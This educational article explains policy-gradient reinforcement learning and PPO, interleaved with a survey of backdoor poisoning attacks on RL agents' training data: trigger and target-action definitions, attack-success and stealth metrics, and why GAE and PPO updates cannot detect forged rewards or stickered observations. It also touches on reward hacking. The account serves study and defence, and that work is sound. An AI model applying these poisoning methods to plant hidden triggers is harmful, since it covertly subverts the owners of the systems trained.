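# Policy-gradient reinforcement learning and backdoor attacks on its training data

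## Agents, rewards and backdoors

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers use it to train game players, robot controllers and the language models behind chatbots. Policy-gradient methods are a large family of reinforcement-learning algorithms that adjust the agent's behaviour directly, in small steps, using experience the agent has just collected. Anyone who can alter that experience before the learning step can train the agent to do something its owner never intended. An attacker can use this access to plant a backdoor, which makes the agent behave normally until a chosen signal appears and then take the action the attacker trained into it.

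### A robot at a junction

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $T$ that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

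A delivery robot is at a junction. The left corridor takes it to the loading bay on the third step, while the right corridor goes round the building and takes it there on the fifth. A flight of stairs is straight ahead. The robot receives a reward of 10 for a delivery, −10 for a fall and 0 for any other step. Its positions are the states, and left, right and ahead are the actions.

The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. Suppose that partway through training the robot turns left half the time, turns right half the time and never drives ahead. To compare the two corridors we need the return, which is the sum of rewards from a given step onward, with later rewards discounted:

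$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the left corridor yields $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$ and the right one $0.9^4 \times 10 \approx 6.56$. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. If the policy turns left and right equally often, the value of the junction is the average of the two returns, about 7.33. If training raises the share of left turns to nine in ten, the value rises to about 7.95, because it depends on the policy as well as the state. Under the original policy, a left turn returns 0.77 more than the junction's value. Most policy-gradient methods learn from this difference, called the advantage.

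Without discounting, the two corridors would be worth the same. The textbook-length survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. An agent that acts ten times a second with $\gamma = 0.95$ therefore looks about two seconds ahead. Because returns are discounted sums of rewards, an attacker who alters one reward changes the return of every earlier step in the same episode.

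Real agents seldom have access to the full state. The robot's camera shows only part of its surroundings. Many papers write $s$ for both the state and the observation, as do the formulas below, but a backdoor's signal is usually in the observation. For example, a sticker on the wall changes the camera picture but not the layout of the corridors.

### Fresh experience and stored experience

On-policy methods learn only from actions the current policy chose, while off-policy methods can learn from actions from any source, including older versions of the policy and human demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning* classifies proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, as on-policy, and Q-learning, which learns the value of each action in each state, as off-policy.

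When the robot turned left half the time, its data gave an estimate of 7.33 for the junction. That estimate is out of date once the robot turns left nine times in ten. PPO therefore runs the current policy for a stretch, called a rollout, stores the data in a rollout buffer, uses them to update the policy and then empties the buffer. A deep Q-network (DQN), the neural-network form of Q-learning, instead keeps old records in a replay buffer and reuses them many times.

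*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) describes an attack that alters finished trajectories. DQN stores an altered trajectory in its replay buffer and can use it in many updates before discarding it. PPO uses the trajectory in the next update and then discards it, though the effect on the network's weights remains. An attacker on PPO has to keep supplying altered data as the policy changes.

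### From image classifiers to agents

Backdoor attacks on training data came from image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who has someone else train a network and checks only its accuracy on held-out images. They added marked images with false labels to the training set. The resulting digit reader mislabelled over 99% of images with a small bright mark in the corner, but its average error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained only on clean data. A second network misread more than 90% of stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs. This method could not be applied directly to reinforcement learning, which has no labels to falsify. In February 2019, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, used PPO to train an agent that crossed a grid to its owner's destination.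 If a signal appeared for a single step, the agent headed for the attacker's destination from then on. A month later, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, planted backdoors in agents that play Atari games by altering observations and rewards. Each group believed its work was the first of its kind, and both papers use "Trojan" as another word for a backdoor. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) used a signal from within the environment, so that a particular move by the opponent in a two-player contest triggered the backdoor.

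### The formal definition

A backdoor has two ingredients. The trigger function $\delta$ takes an ordinary state $s$ and returns $\delta(s)$, the same state with the trigger in it: the junction with a yellow sticker on the wall. The target action $a^+$ is the action the attacker wants there, such as driving ahead to the stairs. Write $M$ for the original task, $\pi$ for the policy that clean training produces, and $\pi^+$ for the policy that comes out of the tampered training. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues state the attacker's two aims as optimization problems. Attack success means a high probability of the target action in triggered states:

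$$\max \; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\pi^+(a^+ \mid \delta(s))\big]$$

Stealth means that, with no trigger present, the backdoored policy earns what a clean one would:

$$\min \; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\big|V^{M}_{\pi^+}(s) - V^{M}_{\pi}(s)\big|\Big]$$

Both averages are also taken over the random variation between training runs. The attacker never sets $\pi^+$ directly, but alters the task so that a share of the steps, called the poisoning rate, carries the trigger. The victim's own learning algorithm then learns $\pi^+$ from this altered task. A perfect attack on the robot would leave the junction's value at 7.95 when the sticker is absent and bring the probability of "ahead" close to 1 whenever it is present.

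When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, an agent will almost never choose the exact target action. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the probability of choosing the target action with the expected distance between it and the action taken. This distance is the largest error in any one component of the action.

Kiourti and colleagues add a condition that the two formulas leave out, which is that a normally trained agent should perform about equally well with and without the trigger. If a sticker over the camera lens makes all robots fall down the stairs, even normally trained ones, the fall is not evidence of a backdoor. The theory in *SleeperNets* also assumes that triggered states never occur in the original task. If they did, the owner's and the attacker's rewards would favor different actions in the same state. Rathbun and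 colleagues expect attacks to still work in practice if this overlap is rare.

### Three things that resemble a backdoor

An adversarial input is a change, often a tiny one, that makes an honestly trained network err at test time. Gu and colleagues call such inputs "bugs in non-malicious models". An attacker who uses one has to find a weakness that already exists, whereas a backdoor attacker freely chooses the trigger and trains the weakness in. The distinction is less clear in the grid experiments of Yang and colleagues. On an empty 23-by-23 grid, a layout absent from its training, their backdoored agent walked to the attacker's destination without the trigger, while the clean agent went to the correct one. The attacker had trained in this behaviour but had not intended the empty grid to set it off. Yang and colleagues suggest counting such accidental signals as a kind of adversarial example.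 The distinction can also be unclear when a trigger carries real information. In a Bitcoin-trading task, Rathbun and colleagues added a separate on/off feature to the observation as their trigger. If they had altered a price instead, the target action might have been the right response to that price, and the result would have looked more like an adversarial example.

Ordinary testing exposes poisoning that merely lowers a model's performance. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier attack on collaborative learning in which poisoning 10% of the training data caused a 99% error rate on one class, which any validation set would have revealed. Testing can also expose a backdoor attack if the agent performs badly when the trigger is absent. *SleeperNets* reports a test of a version of the TrojDRL attack on a car-racing game, in which the agent took the target action 73% of the time when the trigger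 was present. Without the trigger, it earned only 26.6% of a clean agent's return, so no owner who watched it drive would have deployed it.

Reward hacking usually means that an agent collects reward in a way its designers did not intend, with no attacker involved. In an early paper, Kiourti and colleagues instead use the term for the attacker's own tampering with rewards. An agent can also hack a reward that an attacker has corrupted. Rathbun and colleagues construct a small task with a fast route and a slow one, in which the attacker adds a fixed bonus for taking the target action in triggered states. The slow route passes through more states and so offers more chances of a bonus, and under some discount factors the agent learns to prefer it even when no trigger is present. This detour makes the attack less stealthy and harms the agent's performance on the owner's task.

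### Measuring the two aims

Researchers measure the two aims with attack success rate, which is how often the agent takes the target action when the trigger is present, and benign return, which is what the agent earns when the trigger is absent. For example, *SleeperNets* records an episode without the trigger, inserts the trigger into every observation and computes the probability that the agent would choose the target action. To measure stealth, it divides the backdoored agent's return by a clean agent's and caps the result at 100%.

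Such measurements are narrower than the formulas. They cover the states that the recorded episodes happen to visit. And because the episode comes first and the trigger afterwards, the agent never has to act in the situation that its own triggered action would create. Other groups made other choices:

| Work | How the trigger appears | Measure of success | Measure of normal performance |
|---|---|---|---|
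| Yang and colleagues | For one time step | Share of 1,000 trials that end at the attacker's destination | Share that end at the owner's destination |
| Kiourti and colleagues | In nearly every state of a game | Share of target actions, loss of score, steps until a lost life | Score beside that of a normally trained agent |
| Wang and colleagues | As a move by the opponent | Fall in the victim's winning rate | Winning rate against normal opponents |
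| Rathbun and colleagues, *SleeperNets* | In every observation of a recorded episode | Probability of the target action | Return divided by a clean agent's return |

Wang and colleagues report that the trigger cuts the winning rate by 17% to 37%. Those figures cannot be compared with a 73% attack success rate, which is measured over single actions rather than whole games. Even two attack success rates can be hard to compare, because the rate expected by chance may differ. The Atari game Breakout has four actions, so an agent that picked at random would take the target action a quarter of the time. For this reason, Kiourti and colleagues also measure how often a clean agent takes the target action.

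Benign return has a similar problem. Suppose that a clean agent scores 500, a backdoored one 450 and a random one 400. The backdoored agent gets 90% of the clean agent's return, which sounds stealthy. On a scale from the random agent (0%) to the clean one (100%), it gets 50%.

Newer papers have added more measures, but none has become standard. *UNIDOOR* (2025) ranks attacks by a single figure, CP. *TooBadRL* (2025) reports attack success, normal performance and a combined score. Its results show why the separate numbers are useful. On a simulated walking task, one rival attack had a success rate of 0.78 but a normal-performance score of only 0.45. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) compares attacks on three measures, but drops all three when it considers two defences, because those defences measure performance only as overall return.

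Reported success rates can differ widely. *SleeperNets* reports a 100% success rate in all six of its environments, while *Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a baseline success rate of 0.178 on robotic tasks for a set of four attacks that includes SleeperNets. These figures don't contradict each other, because the experiments were different. *SleeperNets* trained PPO agents from scratch and gave them a short list of actions to choose from, whereas the 0.178 comes from simulated robots whose backdoors were added after normal training. Comparisons are most reliable within one study that tests every attack on the same tasks, but even these depend on details such as how the study selects the results it reports. *SleeperNets* tried two reward settings for each attack, averaged each over three training runs, and used the better result in its main comparison.

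## The policy gradient and the advantage

The symbol $\theta$ (theta) stands for all the adjustable weights of a neural-network policy. Training means finding weights that give a high expected return. Policy-gradient methods estimate the gradient, which is how fast the expected return changes as each weight increases, and then move the weights a small step in the gradient's direction. The expected return depends on how the environment responds to each action. The agent has no formula for those responses, but it can estimate the gradient from a record of the states it saw, the actions it took and the rewards it received.

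### A gradient without a model of the environment

A trajectory $\tau$ (tau) is the record of one episode of $H$ steps: each state, the action the agent took there and the reward that followed. Its probability is a product. The environment picks a starting state with probability $\rho(s_0)$, and at every step the policy picks an action and the transition rule $T$ picks the next state:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \rho(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

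Let $G(\tau)$ be the discounted return of the whole episode. The expected return is then a sum over all possible trajectories, each weighted by its probability:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, G(\tau)$$

If the delivery robot turns left and right equally often, this sum is the junction's value of 7.33. New weights would change how often the robot takes each corridor, but not what a trip down that corridor earns. The gradient therefore acts only on the probabilities:

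$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_\tau G(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\tau)$$

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, point out why this form is no use in practice. There are far too many trajectories to add up, and the sum is not an average over trajectories that the agent would meet by running its policy, so the agent cannot estimate it by sampling. A rule from calculus solves the problem. The derivative of $\log x$ is $1/x$, so $\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$. Substituting this puts the probability back in front of each term and turns the sum into an average:

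$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\,G(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\,\big]$$

The formula still contains $p_\theta(\tau)$, and with it the unknown transition rule. But the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms:

$$\log p_\theta(\tau) = \log \rho(s_0) + \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \sum_{t} \log T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The weights $\theta$ appear only in the middle term. The gradients of the other two are zero, and the environment drops out:

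$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\,G(\tau) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The method only has to differentiate the policy network, which standard software does automatically, so it works even when the simulator is a black box. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that the formula differentiates the probability of the sampled actions, not the robot's motion. The agent also does not need to see the full state. According to *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an estimate built on actual returns does not use the Markov assumption, so it also works for a policy that sees only a camera image.

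### REINFORCE and the policy gradient theorem

The simplest algorithm built on this formula is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced for networks with random outputs. The agent runs an episode, multiplies the return by the summed gradients of the log-probabilities of its actions, and takes a step of size $\alpha$, the learning rate:

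$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G(\tau) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Williams proved that the average step equals $\alpha$ times the true gradient, both for tasks with an immediate reward and for episodes with a single reward at the end, but had no general proof that the algorithm converges. He noted that a simple two-action version can settle on the worse action even though its average step always favors the better one. The episodic version was also especially slow, because it spreads credit or blame evenly over every time step.

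Part of that credit is plainly misplaced, since an action cannot affect rewards that came before it. Removing those earlier rewards leaves the average unchanged because of a short identity. The probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

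The earlier rewards are already fixed when the agent chooses its action, so their expected contribution to the gradient is zero and they only add noise. Removing them leaves $\gamma^t G_t$ at step $t$, where $G_t$ is the return from that step onward. Some versions of the algorithm also omit the factor $\gamma^t$. *Reinforcement Learning* keeps it in its basic actor-critic algorithm and omits it from a more advanced one, and Shen and colleagues write the formula without it. Omitting it gives late steps the same weight as early ones, and the result is no longer exactly the gradient of the discounted return.

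Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, wrote the gradient in terms of states instead of trajectories. Let $Q_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on, and let $d_\pi(s)$ measure how often the policy visits $s$, with later visits discounted. The policy gradient theorem is

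$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_s d_\pi(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q_\pi(s,a)$$

Changing a policy also changes which states the agent reaches, so one might expect a term for the gradient of $d_\pi$. There is none. The proof differentiates the value of a state, which gives one term for the change in the action probabilities there and another for the change in the value of the next state:

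$$\nabla_\theta V_\pi(s) = \sum_a \Big[\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q_\pi(s,a) + \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \nabla_\theta V_\pi(s')\Big]$$

Applying the same equation to each later state in turn leaves one $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta\, Q_\pi$ term for every state the agent may visit. An agent that follows its policy automatically visits those states in the right proportions. Sutton and colleagues used this form to give the first proof that a method of this kind, with any differentiable policy, converges to a locally optimal policy, provided the value estimates and step sizes meet certain conditions.

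### Why a baseline helps

REINFORCE is correct on average, but its individual steps can be far from correct. To see this at the junction, suppose that the policy is a softmax over two scores, called logits, one for each corridor. A softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives probabilities. The log-probability of the chosen action has gradient $1-\pi$ in that action's own logit and $-\pi$ in every other, where $\pi$ is the current probability of the action the logit belongs to. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) uses this gradient to analyse the training of language models.

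When each corridor has probability 0.5, a left turn gives an estimate of $8.1 \times 0.5 = 4.05$ for the gradient in the left logit, and a right turn gives $6.56 \times (-0.5) = -3.28$. The true gradient is their average, 0.385. The first estimate is about ten times too large, and the second has the wrong sign. The robot would need many trips to find the small difference between the corridors.

Subtracting 7.33, the value of the junction, from each return changes the result for a left turn to $0.77 \times 0.5 = 0.385$ and for a right turn to $-0.77 \times (-0.5) = 0.385$. The average is unchanged, and the noise is gone because both turns now give the same result. In real tasks, some noise always remains because there are more than two outcomes and returns vary for reasons other than the action.

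The number subtracted is a baseline, $b(s)$. It adds no bias for the same reason that past rewards contribute nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b(s) \times 0 = 0$$

The proof requires that the baseline not depend on the action and that the action be sampled from the policy in that state. The baseline can be any function of the state. A poor choice can increase the variance of the gradient estimate, but the estimate stays correct on average.

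A baseline can also keep learning from reinforcing the worse action. Both of the robot's returns are positive, so without a baseline every trip makes the robot more likely to take the same corridor again, even if it was the longer one. Williams compares such learning to a biased random walk, which can end at the inferior action after an unlucky start. With any baseline between 6.56 and 8.1, a left turn raises the probability of left and a right turn lowers the probability of right, so every update favors the shorter corridor.

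Sutton and colleagues recommend the best available estimate of the value function as the baseline. The quantity that then multiplies each log-probability gradient is an estimate of the advantage:

$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, say that weighting by the true advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance. The baseline that minimizes variance differs from the value function and is harder to estimate. Williams mentions simulations by Peter Dayan in which it seemed to speed up learning only slightly.

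### The critic

The agent's value function is unknown, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it. The policy is the actor, hence the name "actor-critic". The simplest way to train the critic is by regression, adjusting its weights until its output for each stored state is close to the return that followed.

The critic also lets the agent assess an action before the episode ends. After one step, the agent has a reward and a new state, and can compare the critic's estimates before and after. The difference is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

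$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the robot's critic is exact. It values the junction at 7.33 and the first position in the left corridor at 9, because the delivery is one step closer from there. A left turn earns no immediate reward, so its TD error is $0 + 0.9 \times 9 - 7.33 = 0.77$. This is the advantage of turning left, and the robot obtains it two steps before the delivery. In a random environment, a single TD error is noisy, but with an exact critic its average for a given state and action equals the advantage.

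With an inexact critic, the average is wrong too. If the critic valued the left corridor too low, at 7, the TD error would be $0.9 \times 7 - 7.33 = -1.03$, and the update would make the better turn less likely. Schulman and colleagues consider this kind of bias more harmful than variance. More data will average out noise, but a biased estimate can lead the algorithm to a poor policy however much data it has.

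Schulman and colleagues compute the advantages with the old critic before refitting it. If they refitted it first, and it matched the new batch so closely that every TD error became zero, the policy gradient would be zero too. *Reinforcement Learning* recommends training the critic faster than the policy, so that its estimates keep up with the changing agent. Many systems use one network with separate outputs for the policy and the critic, although some researchers find that two networks work better.

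### Generalized advantage estimation

Between the one-step TD error and the full return lie many compromises. The agent can add up actual rewards for $k$ steps and use the critic's estimate for everything after that:

$$\hat{A}_t^{(k)} = \Big(\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i\, r_{t+i}\Big) + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

A small $k$ relies heavily on the critic, and a large $k$ lets in the randomness of many steps. Written in TD errors, the same estimate is $\delta_t + \gamma\delta_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}\delta_{t+k-1}$, because each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) avoids choosing a single $k$. It averages the estimates for all $k$ with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ (lambda), between 0 and 1, for each extra step. The average simplifies to

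$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

In practice, the training code computes the advantages backward from the last step, using $\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda \hat{A}_{t+1}$. The value after the episode ends is zero. If the collected experience stops before the episode ends, the critic's value estimate for the final state replaces the missing rewards.

At $\lambda = 0$, the formula reduces to the TD error alone. At $\lambda = 1$, it becomes the full return minus the critic's estimate, which adds no bias even if the critic is wrong. For values of $\lambda$ in between, TD errors more than about $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ steps ahead have little influence. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.96$, that is about 20 steps.

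Both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ reduce the influence of distant rewards, but they introduce bias under different conditions. Schulman and colleagues treat the undiscounted sum of rewards as the goal, so any $\gamma$ below 1 introduces bias even with a perfect critic. A $\lambda$ below 1 introduces bias only to the extent that the critic is wrong. This may explain why the best $\lambda$ in their experiments was lower than the best $\gamma$.

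Those experiments varied both parameters while keeping the rest of the algorithm fixed. For balancing a pole on a cart, $\lambda$ between 0.92 and 0.99 gave the best results, averaged over 21 runs. For a simulated two-legged walker with 10 powered joint movements, the best range was 0.96 to 0.99, averaged over nine runs. The walker learned a stable gait in the equivalent of 5.8 days of real time. The one-step estimate, $\lambda = 0$, was too biased to work well. When the walker had to stand up from the ground, $\lambda = 1$ did about as well as 0.96, so an intermediate value was not always necessary.

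### Three steps worked through

Take an episode of three steps with rewards 0, 0 and 1. The critic's values for the three states are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.8$. The TD errors are

$$\delta_0 = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.6 - 0.5 = 0.04$$

$$\delta_1 = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.6 = 0.12$$

$$\delta_2 = 1 + 0 - 0.8 = 0.2$$

Since $\gamma\lambda = 0.72$, the advantages, from last to first, are

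$$\hat{A}_2 = 0.2$$

$$\hat{A}_1 = 0.12 + 0.72 \times 0.2 = 0.264$$

$$\hat{A}_0 = 0.04 + 0.72 \times 0.264 \approx 0.230$$

The table compares them with the two extreme settings of $\lambda$.

| Step | Reward | Critic's value | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.8 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.230 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.264 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.20 |

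The only reward comes at the end, but the first action still receives an advantage of 0.230, most of it from the two later TD errors. Adding each advantage to the critic's value gives the critic new targets of about 0.73, 0.86 and 1.

The policy update uses these advantages directly. Suppose that the agent had two actions at the last step, with equal logits, and that the learning rate is 1. The chosen action's logit rises by $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, and the other falls by 0.1. The probability of the chosen action becomes

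$$\frac{e^{0.1}}{e^{0.1} + e^{-0.1}} \approx 0.55$$

An advantage of −0.2 would have lowered the probability to about 0.45. Ten updates in a row with an advantage of 0.2 would raise it from 0.5 to about 0.79. In practice, the critic's estimate of the return would rise during these updates, so the advantage would shrink. PPO also limits how far one batch of data can usefully move a probability. Because a neural network uses the same weights for every state, an update made for one state can change the policy's behaviour in others.

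### No check on the record

Every number in the worked example came from the stored record or from the agent's own two networks. The stored states determine the networks' inputs. The stored actions determine which probabilities change, and the rewards, together with the critic's values, determine how far and in which direction. *Reinforcement Learning* computes GAE from only four inputs: the rewards, the values, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$. If the reward from the environment had been 0 at the last step and someone had changed the stored reward to 1, the advantages would still have been 0.230, 0.264 and 0.2.

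Dropping the transition rule from the gradient made the method practical, but it also means the update never computes how likely a transition was. The update treats a record in which the robot jumps from the loading bay to the top of the stairs the same way as a record of a real trip. The gradient doesn't include the reward function either, so the update cannot work out what reward a step should have received.

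The policy and critic networks cannot replace a separate check for tampered data. A forged reward may produce a large TD error, but so does a lucky discovery, and the algorithm is designed to learn from large TD errors. The critic then trains on the same record, which moves its predictions toward the forged reward and shrinks the error. The policy can compute the probability of a recorded action, but a softmax gives every action a nonzero probability, so no single action in the record is impossible.

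The proofs offer no protection either, because they apply to whatever process produced the data. Suppose a tampered simulator adds a bonus to the robot's reward for driving toward the stairs whenever a yellow sticker is in view. The robot's experience then accurately reflects a different task. Williams's theorem and the policy gradient theorem both apply to that task, so the average update correctly follows the gradient of a return that includes the bonus.

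If someone instead adds the sticker to a stored picture after the trip, the proofs no longer hold exactly. The robot chose its action in response to the original picture, and its policy might have given that action a different probability if the sticker had been there. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that data from a different policy, or from an older version of the same one, bias the gradient estimate, and this is a similar mismatch. The update still runs, and if the stored advantage is positive, it raises the probability of the stored action when the sticker is present, a situation the robot never faced. Detecting either kind of tampering requires information from outside the update, such as a separate log of what the environment sent or a model of which transitions are possible.

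## PPO and the clipped objective

Because the policy gradient needs actions from the current policy, the robot should, strictly speaking, discard its record after every gradient step and drive the corridors again. Collecting experience is often the slow part of training, so engineers would rather take many gradient steps on each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) warn in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that doing this with the ordinary policy gradient often leads to "destructively large policy updates". Their algorithm, PPO, corrects for the change in the policy with a probability ratio and removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1.

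### The probability ratio

Write $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the policy that collected the batch and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy that the update is changing. The probability ratio of a stored action is

$$w_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Most papers write it as $r_t(\theta)$, but $r_t$ already stands for the reward. Multiplying by the ratio turns an average over the old policy's actions into an average over the new policy's actions:

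$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, A(s,a) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\, A(s,a)$$

Suppose the robot turned left half the time while collecting its batch, so the advantages were 0.77 for left and −0.77 for right. An update then raises the probability of left to 0.6. The ratios are 1.2 for left and 0.8 for right, and the weighted average over the old data is $0.5 \times 1.2 \times 0.77 - 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.77 = 0.154$. The junction's value under the new policy is $0.6 \times 8.1 + 0.4 \times 6.56 \approx 7.48$, about 0.15 more than the old 7.33, as the average over the old data predicted.

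The gradient of the ratio is $w_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. On the first step with a new batch, the two policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and the gradient of the objective is the ordinary policy gradient.

The ratio corrects for differences in how the two policies choose actions, but not for differences in which states they visit. If the new policy often visits states that the old one seldom reached, the data contain few samples from those states, and reweighting actions cannot supply more. The estimate can also become very noisy. If the old policy took an action one time in a hundred and the new one takes it half the time, each stored example of that action counts fifty times. The weighted average, known as the surrogate objective, is therefore reliable only while the two policies are close.

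### Trust region policy optimization

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked out how close is close enough. They measured the change in a policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}$$

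Moving the robot from 50% left turns to 60% gives a divergence of 0.02, and moving it to 90% gives 0.51. They proved that the new policy's true return is at least the surrogate's estimate minus a penalty, $C$ times the largest divergence in any state, where

$$C = \frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2} \max_{s,a} |A(s,a)|$$

Maximizing the estimate minus the penalty never makes the policy worse, provided the advantages are known exactly. But the penalty is so large that it allows only tiny steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a largest advantage of 0.77, $C$ is about 277, so raising the share of left turns from 50% to 60% would gain 0.154 but incur a penalty of more than 5. The best step under this guarantee raises the share to only about 50.14%.

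Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) therefore replaces the penalty with a limit $\delta$, chosen by the engineer, and averages the divergence over the visited states instead of taking the largest one:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_t\big[w_t(\theta)\, \hat{A}_t\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_t\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big] \le \delta$$

The formal guarantee no longer applies after these changes, though in experiments the policy still tended to improve steadily. As *Reinforcement Learning* explains, TRPO approximates the objective with a linear function and the divergence with a quadratic one. It finds the best direction with the conjugate gradient method, then shortens the step until the policy satisfies the limit on divergence. This takes a lot of computation. According to the PPO paper, TRPO also doesn't work with networks that share weights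 between the policy and the critic, or that use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

### The clipped objective

PPO drops the constraint and changes the objective instead:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(w_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function leaves a ratio inside the band alone and replaces one outside it with the nearest edge. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Four cases show the effect:

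| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective (the smaller) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | Zero |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | Lowers the action's probability |
| +2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Raises the action's probability |
| −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | Zero |

A good action that is already 1.5 times as likely as before needs no further increase from this batch. The objective stays at 2.4 even if the ratio rises further, so the sample contributes no gradient. A bad action whose probability has already halved also contributes no gradient. In the middle two cases, the policy has moved in the wrong direction, perhaps because of other samples, and the gradient remains so that training can correct this.

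Taking the minimum preserves that gradient. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried the clipped term alone, which has zero gradient in all four cases, and found that it performed extremely badly.

Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the PPO objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with a million steps of training on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 had an average score of 0.82, against 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. The best version with a KL penalty scored 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the score was −0.39, because on one task the trained agent did far worse than a random policy.

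### The full loss and the algorithm

PPO also has to train the critic, and it often includes a bonus for keeping the policy random enough to explore. The full objective is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[L_t^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) - c_1\big(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\big)^2 + c_2\, S[\pi_\theta](s_t)\Big]$$

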